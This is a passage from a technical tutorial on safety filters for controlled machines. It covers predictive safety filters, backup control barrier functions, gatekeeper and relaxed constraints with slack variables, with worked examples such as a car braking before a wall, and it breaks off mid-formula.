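They choose the smallest μ that satisfies the constraints. Because μ is the only unknown, a formula can replace the quadratic program. For the coasting car at 12 metres, μ is 0.8. The mixture is always admissible if the set of admissible actions is convex, as it is when each actuator has its own upper and lower limit.

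### The predictive safety filter

The backup policy in the methods so far is fixed in advance. A predictive safety filter instead works out a new fallback plan at each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the basic version, for a plan of N steps:

choose admissible actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖, so that every predicted state is safe and the last one, x_N, is in the terminal set.

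The filter applies u₀ and then solves the problem again from the new state. If the nominal action can begin such a plan, u₀ equals the nominal action. The plan's remaining actions are the fallback, which can vary by state, such as braking in one and swerving in another. With the same terminal set and number of steps, the filter therefore has a solution from every state from which a fixed backup policy could keep the system safe, and possibly from others.

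The terminal set makes the filter recursively feasible. If the problem has a solution now, one can construct a solution for the next step:

1. The current plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} takes the machine through x₁, x₂ and so on to x_N, which is in the terminal set.
2. The filter applies u₀, and the machine arrives at x₁ as predicted.
3. Drop u₀ from the plan. The remaining actions still take the machine safely from x₁ to x_N.
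4. The terminal set is forward invariant under a known policy. Add that policy's action at x_N to the end of the plan, so that the machine stays in the terminal set for one more step.
5. The new plan has N admissible actions, passes only through safe states and ends in the terminal set. It is therefore a solution from x₁.

The same argument applies at every later step, so the shifted plan is always available, even if the optimiser finds no better one.

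The grid car from the deletion example starts 6 cells from the wall at a speed of 3 cells per step, and the terminal set contains the states in which the car is stationary. With N = 3, the plan is to slow down three times, which takes the car to 3, 1 and then 0 cells from the wall. After the first move, the shifted plan is to slow down twice and then stay put for one step. After the second, it is to slow down once and then stay put for two steps.

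The one-second planner that coasted for too long had no terminal set. Its last plan ended at the wall with the car still moving, so there was no safe action to add. If its plans had to end with the car at rest, it would have no solution at 10 metres per second, however far away the wall was.

For nonlinear machines, the optimisation is often non-convex, and Agrawal and Panagou warn that solving it can be slow or fail unexpectedly. The proof shows that a solution exists, but not that a solver will find it in time. If the solver fails, the filter can use the shifted plan, which it already has.

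The table shows how hard each method would brake the car, in metres per second squared, at three distances if the car approaches at 10 metres per second and the nominal policy coasts. Decisions are 0.1 seconds apart, the backup CBF uses the settings above, and the predictive filter plans 21 steps, enough to coast for one step and then stop.

| Distance | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper | Backup CBF | Predictive safety filter |
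|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10.5 m | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 m | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10.5 metres, the predictive filter brakes only as much as it must. This uses up the spare half-metre, so the car has to brake fully from the next step on. The backup CBF starts braking earlier but more gradually. How often each method interferes in practice also depends on the backup policy.

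### Conditions for the guarantees

The proofs assume that the machine starts in a state from which the fallback works. Bastani assumes that the robot starts in the terminal set, for example standing still, and gatekeeper requires a valid committed trajectory at the start. A car with a two-second horizon that starts a kilometre from the wall at 12 metres per second is outside R(2). Model predictive shielding would brake and soon bring the car into R(2), but the predictive safety filter's optimization problem would have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger address such cases by relaxing the constraints.

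The model also has to be exact, because each proof relies on the machine arriving where the filter predicted. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the filter brakes too late. The model includes everything else that moves, so the overtaking plan is safe only if the lorry and any oncoming traffic behave as predicted. Some versions allow for disturbances, such as the one in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019).

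The machine must be able to stay in the terminal set forever. Parking is a poor fallback on a railway crossing, and hovering works for a drone only until its battery runs out. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues include the remaining fuel in the state, so that running out of fuel counts as a violation. They also note that a set of resting states may have no volume, so the slightest disturbance pushes the machine out of it. The backup policy should then pull the machine back, or the designer should find a larger invariant region around those states.

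Finally, the sample points along the simulated trajectory must be close enough together, because the machine could leave the safe set between two of them. If h changes by at most L per second along the trajectory and the samples are δ seconds apart, then h can fall at most Lδ/2 below its value at the nearest sample, so requiring a margin of Lδ/2 at every sample keeps the machine in the safe set between samples. For a car moving at up to 10 metres per second, with samples every 0.1 seconds, that margin is half a metre. Like any CBF, a backup CBF needs a further margin if the computer holds each action between decisions, whereas model predictive shielding already simulates the nominal action for the whole step.

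## How much depends on which backup policy is chosen?

Suppose the designer of the car's safety filter wants a comfortable ride and chooses a backup policy that brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, although the brakes can deliver 5. At 10 metres per second, this backup needs 25 metres to stop. At that speed, the filter treats a car between 10 and 25 metres from the wall as unrecoverable, even though full braking would save it. The gentler backup also takes 5 seconds to stop the car instead of 2, so the computer has to simulate a longer trajectory.

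If the car approaches from far away, the only drawback is that the filter intervenes earlier. But suppose the car starts 20 metres from the wall, perhaps because its sensors have only just detected the wall. Model predictive shielding predicts that the backup will fail but still applies it, following its usual rule. The car brakes at 2 metres per second squared and hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The method's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only to starts in the policy's recoverable set.

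### One backup, three filters

Filters that share a backup policy can still differ in how often they override the nominal policy. Kim and colleagues compared backup CBFs, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper by their filter-inactive sets, the states at which each filter leaves the nominal action unchanged.

Model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper, so its filter-inactive set lies inside gatekeeper's. Kim and colleagues also prove a less direct relation between gatekeeper and backup CBFs. If a backup CBF is inactive at some state and at all nearby states in the backup policy's recoverable set, the machine follows the nominal policy for a short time without leaving that set. The backup policy would still work at the end of that time, so gatekeeper has a valid switching time and also leaves the nominal action unchanged. The proof doesn't cover states on the edge of the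 inactive region, where the backup CBF may have to intervene immediately afterwards.

That short time may be less than one control step, but in practice gatekeeper tests only whole steps. For example, if the coasting car's backup is full braking, a backup CBF with a gain of 40 per second and continuous updates doesn't brake until the car is 10.25 metres from the wall. A gatekeeper with steps of 0.1 seconds would brake earlier, at 10.3 metres, because one more step of coasting would take the car to 9.3 metres.

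Kim and colleagues use the phrase "safety evaluation on backup" for a common cause of unnecessary interventions. The filter checks whether the backup would work now or one step from now, so it may override a nominal policy that would have stayed safe. In one of their simulations, a robot has to avoid a disc. The nominal policy passes on one side of the disc, and the backup policy heads for a line on the other side. While the robot is approaching the disc, the backup can steer it straight into the disc, but once the robot has passed, the backup works again. Gatekeeper can find this later time to switch, and it let the nominal policy run unchanged in a visibly larger region than the other two filters did.

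In a second simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway, with a pocket in its side, to reach a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to drive into the pocket and wait. With a backup CBF or model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, left when switching to the backup later would still keep it safe, and reached the goal.

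The third simulation used a detailed car model on a five-lane highway. The car's lane was clear, but another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the backup policy was to change to an empty lane further over. The backup CBF and model predictive shielding made the car change lanes unnecessarily, while gatekeeper let it drive straight. The table gives averages over five trials for the hallway and the highway.

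| Task | Filter | Nominal action kept | Average switching time | Reached goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | – | no | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 0.06 s | no | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 6.00 s | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | – | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 0.03 s | yes | 2.64 ms |
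| Highway | Gatekeeper | 100% | 6.00 s | yes | 3.63 ms |

Gatekeeper can test its switching times in parallel, which reduced its computing time to 1.30 milliseconds in the hallway and 2.97 on the highway without changing the robot's behaviour.

Five trials per task are too few to estimate a success rate. A filter that succeeded only 55 per cent of the time would still pass all five trials about one time in twenty. The trials varied the robot's starting conditions, but the arrangement of obstacles on the highway stayed the same. The theorems explain why gatekeeper should intervene less, but the size of its advantage depends on the task. In both tasks, a filter does better if it searches past a moment when the backup is unavailable, whereas in front of the wall a longer search gains nothing. Panagou co-wrote the comparison and also helped develop gatekeeper.

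### Longer horizons and larger terminal sets

A longer horizon can enlarge the policy's recoverable set, but no horizon would help the car that starts 20 metres from the wall, because the gentle backup hits the wall from there. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, give a similar example with an inverted pendulum, where they had already chosen the horizon that made the set as large as that backup allowed.

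*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) simulates a drone limited mainly by the length of the horizon. The drone had to descend into a slot one metre wide, from a height of 11 metres to a goal at height zero. Its backup policy was to climb back out and hover at 12 metres, and the terminal set was a small region around that hovering state. With a 5-second horizon, the drone stopped at 8.64 metres, because from any lower it couldn't get back to the terminal set within 5 seconds. With 7.5 seconds it stopped at 5.04 metres, and with 10 seconds it reached the goal.

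Uzun and Daş's method keeps the 5-second horizon and enlarges the terminal set during the flight. The computer simulates the backup from states the drone is likely to need and stores a chain of overlapping balls along each trajectory. From any state in one ball, the backup takes the drone to the next ball, and the last ball lies in the original terminal set or in a ball stored earlier. They prove that the balls and the original terminal set together are forward invariant under the backup policy. A simulation can therefore stop when it reaches a ball, because the rest of the way back is already verified.

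In the simulation, the computer added balls three times. The lowest height at which the drone could safely hover fell from 8.64 metres to 5.33, then 2.36, then −0.49, and the drone reached the goal. The saving in computation was small. Simulating the backup took 1.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.5 for the 10-second horizon, but the 6,229 stored balls added as much as half a millisecond to the rest of the calculation. Searching for new balls took more computing time in the background.

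Designers can also enlarge the terminal set before operation. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses polynomial optimisation to compute a larger set from which the machine can reach the original one, together with a controller that makes the larger set forward invariant. The filter then uses this set and controller as its terminal set and backup policy.

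### One policy to arrive and another to stay

The policy that is easiest to verify near the terminal set may be a poor one for getting there. Suppose the designer has verified the gentle braking policy only for speeds up to 2 metres per second, and uses the states from which it can stop the car as the terminal set. Full braking slows a car from 10 to 2 metres per second in 9.6 metres, and the gentle policy then stops it in 1 more metre. The car can therefore recover from 10.6 metres away, instead of 25 with gentle braking alone, and the proof for the gentle policy still applies once the car enters the terminal set.

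Van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, develop this idea for backup CBFs. Their combined policy is

u = (1 − η(x))u_e + η(x)u_b,

where u_b is the verified backup action and u_e comes from a separate policy for reaching the terminal set. The weight η is 1 throughout the terminal set, so only the verified policy acts there. Just outside, η changes smoothly, because a backup CBF needs derivatives of the simulated trajectory. The policy that produces u_e needs no invariance proof, but it must respect the actuator limits. If the designer chooses it badly, the filter may certify nothing beyond the terminal set.

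One test used a particle that could accelerate at up to 1 unit and had to stay between two limits. The verified policy acted like a damped spring, and its gains had to be small enough that the command never reached the actuator limits inside the terminal set. Multiplying the gains by 30 outside that set gave a much larger recoverable set for the same 2-second horizon. A smooth approximation of the policy that reaches the centre as fast as possible also gave a much larger recoverable set.

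In a drone-landing simulation like the one with the slot, the standard backup CBF kept the drone near its terminal set. With a separate policy for reaching the set, the drone got much closer to the goal but still didn't land. It reached the goal only when the filter also adjusted that policy's gains during flight to move the simulated endpoint deeper into the terminal set. All three versions kept the drone safe.

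### Several backup policies

A driver approaching a stopped lorry might avoid it by swerving left, swerving right or braking, depending on the traffic. If a designer supplies a backup policy for each manoeuvre, a state is recoverable if at least one of the policies works from there. The union of the policies' recoverable sets is controlled invariant, since the car can keep following whichever policy works from its current state.

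But the car has to commit to one manoeuvre, because averaging a left swerve and a right swerve could steer it into the lorry. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) warns that naively mixing manoeuvres may not give a safe action and may make the control jump. One rule it suggests is to consider a different manoeuvre only once the current one is no longer possible and the underlying backup controller has taken over. If none of the alternatives works, that controller keeps running.

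Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, avoid explicit switching by putting all the backup sets into one quadratic program. For sets described by functions h₁, h₂ and so on, let h be the largest of their values at the current state. The program requires

hⱼ' ≥ −α(hⱼ) − ωρ(hⱼ − h) for every j,

where the optimiser chooses ω ≥ 0 along with the action. The function ρ is zero when its argument is zero and positive otherwise. The set with the largest margin therefore keeps its full barrier condition, while a larger ω relaxes the others. To use this with backup policies, Ong and colleagues apply the same relaxation to every sampled point on every simulated backup trajectory.

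For a union of good sets, the theorem also requires that wherever the sets overlap, some admissible action satisfies the conditions of all of them at once, or at least of those tied for the largest margin. A car exactly halfway between needing to swerve left and needing to swerve right could fail this requirement, so the program could be infeasible even if each backup works separately.

Ong and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simulated spacecraft. One was a satellite with tightly limited torque that had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. They built five small terminal sets, one around the fixed direction and four around directions tilted 40 degrees from it. The nominal policy's target path wove in and out of the permitted region. With all five sets, the satellite could follow the path up to the edge of the region, which it couldn't do with one set.

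The other spacecraft orbited the asteroid Bennu with thrusters that could accelerate it by only 0.00025 metres per second squared. It had to avoid a debris field and stay close enough to the asteroid to collect useful data. The four terminal sets surrounded circular orbits of different sizes. A single CBF without a backup kept the spacecraft far from its target orbit. Combining four CBFs brought it closer, and so did enlarging one set with a backup policy. It tracked the target orbit best when the filter used four backup policies. These demonstrations show that merging can help, but they can't confirm that the compatibility condition holds at every state.

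### Building a backup for a particular machine

Designers often choose a backup policy and terminal set by physical intuition. *Braking within Barriers* points out that earlier studies didn't always verify that their terminal sets were forward invariant, and proposes a systematic construction:

1. Choose a resting state inside the safe set that the actuators can hold without reaching their limits.
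2. Design a controller that cancels the machine's nonlinear behaviour and returns it to that state like a stable linear system.
3. Solve a Lyapunov equation, which gives the shape of an ellipsoid that is forward invariant for the linear system.
4. Shrink the ellipsoid until it lies inside the safe set and the controller never reaches its limits within it.

The last step is necessary because the linear equations stop describing the machine once an actuator reaches its limit. The controller may clip its commands outside the ellipsoid because the simulation accounts for the clipping. An aggressive controller returns the machine to rest faster but requires more from the actuators, which can make the ellipsoid smaller.

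One example is the one-dimensional system x' = x³ + u, where u is between −0.5 and 0.75 and x must stay between −1 and 1. The chosen terminal set runs only from about −0.22 to 0.22. The recoverable states (the viability kernel) run from about −0.91 to 0.79, because beyond those points the drift is stronger than the actuator. This backup policy returns the system to the terminal set from every state strictly between those limits, so with a long enough horizon the filter can certify almost the entire kernel.

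The main application is a truck braking with its left wheels on a good surface and its right wheels on a slippery one. The left wheels can brake three times as hard as the right, so full braking on both sides makes the truck turn and possibly spin. Applying equal braking force to both sides would prevent this but lengthen the stopping distance. The safe set therefore limits how fast the truck turns and how far it slides sideways. The nominal policy brakes as hard as possible, while the backup policy brakes more gently and steadies the truck's rotation.

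In a simulated stop from 25 metres per second, full braking gave the truck the shortest stopping distance but far exceeded the limits on its sideways motion. A standard CBF-QP that clipped its commands after solving the problem also exceeded the limits, and its stopping distance was the longest. The backup CBF started reducing the braking forces earlier than the standard CBF-QP and kept the truck within the limits, with a stopping distance between those of the other two methods.

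The general proof doesn't fully cover this truck. The brakes have little direct effect on the sideways slip, so the terminal set differs from the one the construction would give. *Braking within Barriers* instead checks the set's invariance by plotting the condition at several moments of the simulation. The terminal set also moves when the driver steers, but the filter assumes that the steering angle stays constant over its 0.1-second horizon. A longer horizon would make that assumption less accurate, but the short one leaves the backup little time to enlarge the terminal set, which covers only about 2 per cent of the safe set's area in the plane of slip and turning rate.

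Some limits depend on both the state and the action. A motor's power, for example, is its torque times its speed, so a torque allowed at low speed may exceed the power limit at high speed. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Kiss and colleagues, 2026) handles this by substituting the backup policy's action into each limit. Each limit then depends only on the state, so the filter can check it along the simulated trajectory. The filter also applies the original limits to the action it actually takes. The backup action satisfies both sets of conditions, so the problem is recursively feasible.

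One test used an inverted pendulum with a backup policy that cancels gravity and slows the rotation. With the test's parameters and the pendulum upright, the filter could certify an angular speed of up to about 1.2 radians per second if only the angle were limited. Adding the torque limit lowers this to about 1.07, and adding the power limit as well lowers it to about 1.0. These reductions depend on the backup policy as well as the motor, because another policy would use torque and power differently. In simulations from two starting states, the backup CBF kept the pendulum within every limit. A high-order CBF program with the same torque and power limits became infeasible, and the pendulum exceeded both limits.

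### When stopping is not safe

The robot can safely stand still in front of a fixed wall, but not in the hallway, where the moving obstacle fills the whole width. Kim and colleagues therefore used the pocket and the goal region as the terminal set, and the robot has to reach one of them in time. If the pocket is 6 metres away, the robot needs at least 4 seconds to reach it, and the obstacle travels 12 metres in that time.

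Studies also vary in how rigorously they show that the backup keeps the machine inside the terminal set. The Lyapunov construction guarantees this for the model, while the truck study relies on plots from its simulated scenario. Uzun and Daş shrink their ellipsoid around the drone's hovering state to allow for nonlinear behaviour, but assume that it meets their invariance condition.

Even a complete proof covers only the hazards in the model. The pocket is a valid terminal set because the simulated obstacle never enters it. If another robot could enter, the designer would have to include that robot's position in the state and show that the backup policy could still avoid a collision. A proof that a car can remain parked in front of a wall does not cover traffic approaching from behind unless the safe set accounts for that traffic.

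## What can a controller do when no action is safe?

The car that coasted for one step too long is now 9.5 metres from the wall and approaching it at 10 metres per second. It will crash whatever the controller does, but the controller still determines how hard. If the car brakes fully and immediately, it hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second. If it brakes only when the next-position check fails, half a metre from the wall, it hits at 9.7 metres per second. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, early braking removes 95 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before impact, compared with 5 per cent for late braking.

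A controller with hard constraints doesn't make this choice, because an infeasible problem has no solution. The brakes then follow whatever the programmer wrote to handle solver errors, which might be to repeat the last command or send zero.

### Violations that can be undone

Suppose the wall at p = 0 is replaced by a painted stop line. The car that brakes from 9.5 metres stops half a metre past the line and can reverse. The equations are the same as for the wall, because the model p' = v does not include collisions. A proof that a controller returns the car to the safe set is useful only for the stop line, since a real car would hit the wall before it could return.

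Many limits are like the stop line, such as a temperature limit with some tolerance or a lane edge beside an empty hard shoulder. Designers also create such limits when they add a margin to a dangerous one, like the extra 2 metres in front of the wall in Moon and colleagues' simulation.

No command can exceed the actuator limits, so *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) keeps them hard and relaxes only the limits on the state, which come from specifications such as a speed limit. This is common practice, but it treats the constraint against hitting a wall the same way as the constraint against crossing a stop line.

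### Slack variables

The simplest way to relax a constraint is to let the optimiser violate it by an amount ξ, called a slack variable, and charge for the violation. For the CBF-QP this gives:

choose an admissible u and a slack ξ ≥ 0 that minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + ρξ², subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) − ξ.

Every admissible action satisfies the constraint if ξ is large enough, so the program always has a solution. The weight ρ determines how heavily a violation is penalized.

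In the earlier example, with the car 12 metres from the wall, the high-order condition with both gains equal to 1 required braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the brakes could deliver only 5. Adding a slack ξ changes the condition to u ≥ 8 − ξ. If the nominal policy coasts and ρ is 1, the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. If ρ is 5/3 or more, it brakes fully, as it should.

Predictive control uses a slack for each step of the plan. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that infeasibility is to be expected when a controller uses a linear model of a nonlinear machine, and that without slack some other controller would have to take over. A typical relaxed problem is:

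minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖² + the sum of (λ₁ξᵢ + λ₂ξᵢ²) over the plan, subject to h(xᵢ) ≥ −ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ admissible.

*Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) relaxes even the actuator limits for later steps of the plan, but not for the action the machine is about to take. The problem then always has a solution, but the plan may include future braking that the brakes can't deliver.

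### Exact penalties

A relaxed program should violate a constraint only when it has to, but whether it meets this standard depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its size. At 16 metres from the wall, the same high-order condition requires braking at 4 metres per second squared, which the brakes can deliver. The table shows what the relaxed program does if the nominal policy coasts.

| Penalty on the slack | Weight | Braking (m/s²) | Slack |
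|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | 99 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| Linear | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear | 8 or more | 4 | 0 |

With a quadratic penalty, the car never brakes quite hard enough. The slope of ρξ² is zero at ξ = 0, so a small violation adds almost nothing to the objective, while braking slightly less always lowers the rest of it. A linear penalty has the same slope everywhere. If that slope exceeds the rate at which violating the constraint lowers the rest of the objective, the solution is the same as in the original problem, and the penalty is called exact.

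The threshold of 8 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the designer loosened the constraint slightly. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states the general rule that each constraint's weight must be at least as large as its multiplier. The multiplier varies from state to state, so the designer needs a weight at least as large as the multiplier in every state. For this car, a weight of 20 is enough, because the cost ‖u − u_nom‖² never changes at a rate above 20 per unit of u.

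Later papers usually credit the method to Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). Its main attraction, according to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), is that the controller behaves as if the constraints were hard whenever it can satisfy them. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) recommend combining a linear penalty, for exactness, with a quadratic penalty, to discourage large violations. They state the exactness result for convex problems.

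*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear penalty term does harm, but a small penalty can prevent recovery. Didier and Zeilinger simulated a pendulum that started at more than three times its permitted speed, with a nominal policy that kept pushing it towards its angle limit. A relaxed predictive filter brought the pendulum back within its limits when the penalty was large, but not when it was low.

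### A solvable program and an unsafe action

Slack guarantees that the solver returns an action, but Zinage and Bakolas point out that the action may be unsafe, since any positive slack violates the barrier condition. They also cite Robinson's counterexample, a quadratic program that has a unique solution at every state, but whose solution changes arbitrarily steeply near one of them. The barrier theorem requires a Lipschitz controller, so it wouldn't apply there even with no slack.

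The amount of slack is also a poor measure of danger. The program needs a slack of at least 3 at 12 metres with κ = 1, when the car can still stop, but none at 8 metres with κ = 4, when a crash is certain. If the nominal policy coasts, the filter with κ = 4 uses the smallest possible slack at every step and brakes so late that the car hits at about 7 metres per second. Full braking from 8 metres would have reduced the impact speed to 4.5 metres per second.

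Relaxing the next-position check works even worse. When the car is half a metre from the wall, its predicted position a tenth of a second later is 50 centimetres past the wall if it coasts and 47.5 centimetres past if it brakes fully. The difference is so small that a linear penalty needs a weight of 2,000 before the car brakes fully. With a weight of 100, the car brakes at only 0.25 metres per second squared.

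A single relaxed step may still be harmless if the machine has some margin left. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, work out how many such steps a filter can afford. They call a step good if h' + κh stays at or above a chosen margin δ, and bad otherwise, and they assume that even a bad step never goes below −ν. If a window of W steps starts in the safe set and contains at most M bad steps, it also ends in the safe set, provided that

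ν ≤ δ·μᴹ(1 − μᵂ⁻ᴹ)/(1 − μᴹ), with μ = e^(−κT),

where T is the length of a step. The formula assumes the worst order, in which all the bad steps come last and leave no time to recover. With κ = 1 per second and ten steps of 0.1 seconds, a filter can afford two bad steps of up to about 2.5δ each, or five of up to 0.6δ.

The result covers only the end of the window, so h can fall below zero in between. It also assumes that the actuators can always keep the shortfall below ν, which may not hold when the brakes are too weak. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that switching controllers can't help once the system is in a state from which it can't recover. In their simulations, the filter switched to a more cautious barrier condition when it had used up its budget. In the hardest scenario, with an uncertainty of 5 metres in a pedestrian's position, 94 to 96 per cent of 300 runs ended without a collision.

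### Relaxing a whole plan

The predictive safety filter from the section on backup policies has no solution if a gust or a bad start puts the machine somewhere from which no safe plan reaches the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger begin their repair with a two-stage version:

1. Find the plan with the smallest total slack, ignoring the nominal action.
2. Fix those slacks. Among the plans that stay within them, choose the one whose first action is closest to the nominal action.

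The first stage sets the size of the constraint violation, so the nominal policy can't gain more freedom through a larger one. This leaves no weight to tune between limiting the violation and following the nominal policy. If no slack is needed, the filter gives the same action as the hard-constrained filter. The first stage depends only on the state, so the computer can solve it while the nominal controller is still calculating its action.

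This version always has a solution, but it may never bring the machine back within its constraints. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint by 0.1 two steps from now, so its slacks are 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0. One step later, the rest of the plan has slacks 0, 0.1, 0, 0, which still total 0.1. The optimiser could then switch to a different plan with the same total that puts the violation further ahead, and do so again at the next step, because nothing in the problem requires the total to decrease.

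### Making the total slack fall

Wabersich and Zeilinger make two changes to the first stage. They tighten the constraints a little more at each step of the plan, and they use a barrier function for the terminal set. With the sign convention used so far, the problem becomes:

J(x) is the smallest value of wξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖ over all admissible plans and non-negative slacks that satisfy h(xᵢ) ≥ Δᵢ − ξᵢ for every i below N and h_f(x_N) ≥ −ξ_N.

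The margins Δᵢ start at zero and increase along the plan. The function h_f is positive inside the terminal set and zero on its boundary. The weight on the terminal slack is w.

Suppose the tightening margin i steps ahead is Δᵢ = 0.05i. The state that violates the original constraint by 0.1 two steps ahead then needs a slack of 0.2. It needs 0.15 one step later, because the margin shrinks as the state gets closer, and 0.1 when the machine reaches it. After that, the slack drops out of the plan. The total slack therefore falls at every step if the machine keeps to its plan, and the machine may switch only to a plan whose total is at least as low. It still violates the original constraint by 0.1 when it passes through that state.

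The tightening doesn't help if the plan ends outside the terminal set. For that case, h_f must be a control barrier function on a larger region around the terminal set, so that from anywhere in the region some admissible action brings the state closer. The proof adds this action to the end of the old plan. The old endpoint then becomes an ordinary step of the new plan, and there are three possibilities:

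- If the old endpoint is in the terminal set, the new plan also ends there, and the total falls because of the tightening or because the slack of the current step drops out.
- If it is outside the terminal set but within the tightened constraints, the terminal slack falls and no new slack appears.
- If it violates the tightened constraints, the terminal slack falls but a new slack appears. The total still falls if w is large enough.

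The weight w is large enough if w ≥ ĉ/ε, where ĉ is the largest constraint violation in the region around the terminal set and ε is the smallest decrease in the terminal slack in the third case.

J therefore behaves like a barrier function, except that it is zero at states that need no slack and positive elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger call it a predictive control barrier function. They prove that the set where J is zero is asymptotically stable, so the machine stays close to it after a small disturbance and converges to it over time. The tightening makes this set slightly smaller than the set of states from which the original filter has a solution.

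The guarantee applies from every state with J(x) ≤ wγ, where γ is the largest terminal slack for which h_f still works. A larger w enlarges this region, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest making w as large as the solver can handle numerically. The proof also requires continuous dynamics, bounded sets of states and actions, an exact model, no further disturbances and an optimiser that finds the true minimum. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the return takes or how large the violation becomes along the way.

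### Two simulated recoveries

Wabersich and Zeilinger first tested the method on an unstable linear system with two state variables,

x(k+1) = [1.05 1; 0 1]x(k) + [1; 0.5]u(k),

where both variables and the action had to stay between −1 and 1. With a 20-step plan, the states that needed no slack filled almost the whole permitted square. Simulated trajectories from the edge of the guaranteed region, well outside the square, all returned.

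The other example was a car travelling along a lane at about 5 metres per second. It had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line and within 45 degrees of the lane's direction. The controller could change the steering angle only at a limited rate, could brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and planned 50 steps ahead, each lasting 0.05 seconds. The car could be at the edge of the lane without needing slack only if it wasn't heading outwards. The simulations started from the extreme points of the guaranteed region, and again every trajectory returned.

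Both examples involved violations that a controller can undo. The simulated car had left its lane, but there was nothing solid beside the road. The theorem would have predicted a return to the lane even if there had been a wall.

### Learning the predictive barrier function

Solving two planning problems at every step is slow. Didier and Zeilinger train a neural network to approximate J from states that they have solved in advance, so the filter only has to look one step ahead. If the network's estimate Ĵ is zero or less at the state that the nominal action leads to, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it does the following:

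1. Find D, the largest amount by which any admissible action would reduce Ĵ in one step.
2. Choose the admissible action closest to the nominal one that reduces Ĵ by at least cD, with c between 0 and 1.

The second problem always has a solution, because the action found in the first step is feasible for it. If every action raises Ĵ, then D is negative, and the filter sets c to 1 and takes the action that raises Ĵ least.

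Didier and Zeilinger train a network to approximate J rather than the filter's action because J is continuous, whereas the best action can jump, for example when a car heads straight for an obstacle and could swerve either way. If the network's error never exceeds ε, the guaranteed decrease in J at each step is at most 4ε smaller. If the errors and disturbances are too small to push the machine out of the region where the guarantee holds, it converges to a neighbourhood of the safe states, though not necessarily to the safe states themselves.

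Errors also cause unnecessary interventions. J is zero at every safe state, so a slight overestimate makes a safe state look unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger therefore give the network negative training values at safe states, based on how much margin the best plan leaves. They tested this on a pendulum with networks that were deliberately too small to fit the data. The table shows the total size of the interventions relative to the total for the exact method.

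| Training values at safe states | c | States that need slack | States that need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1.05 | 9.33 |
| Negative | 1 | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.41 | 1.92 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.35 |

A smaller c reduces the interventions, but the pendulum takes longer to return.

A second test used a simulated miniature racing car among nine obstacles, with a nominal controller that ignored them. The car started at 3 metres per second from five positions and avoided every obstacle. Approving a nominal action took 0.26 milliseconds on average and replacing one took 37 milliseconds, compared with 500 milliseconds for the exact method. But the car's control step was 20 milliseconds, so this implementation of the learned filter was still too slow when it had to intervene. Collecting the training data took 20 hours on 48 processor cores.

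### Returning by a deadline

An ordinary barrier condition with an extended class-K function also drives a state outside the safe set back towards it, but doesn't require the state to reach it in finite time. With α(h) = γh, the condition only requires the violation to shrink exponentially. If a cart that controls its velocity directly starts 1 metre past a line and γ is 1 per second, it can still be about 5 centimetres past the line after 3 seconds.

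One remedy is to require h' ≥ c|h|^q outside the set, with q between 0 and 1. The violation then ends within |h(0)|^(1−q)/(c(1−q)) seconds. In *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the required rate changes infinitely steeply at the boundary, which can make the action chatter, and that the condition can easily require more than the actuators can deliver.

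Their alternative aims for a point inside the set. For some r > 0, they require

h' ≥ −k(h − r),

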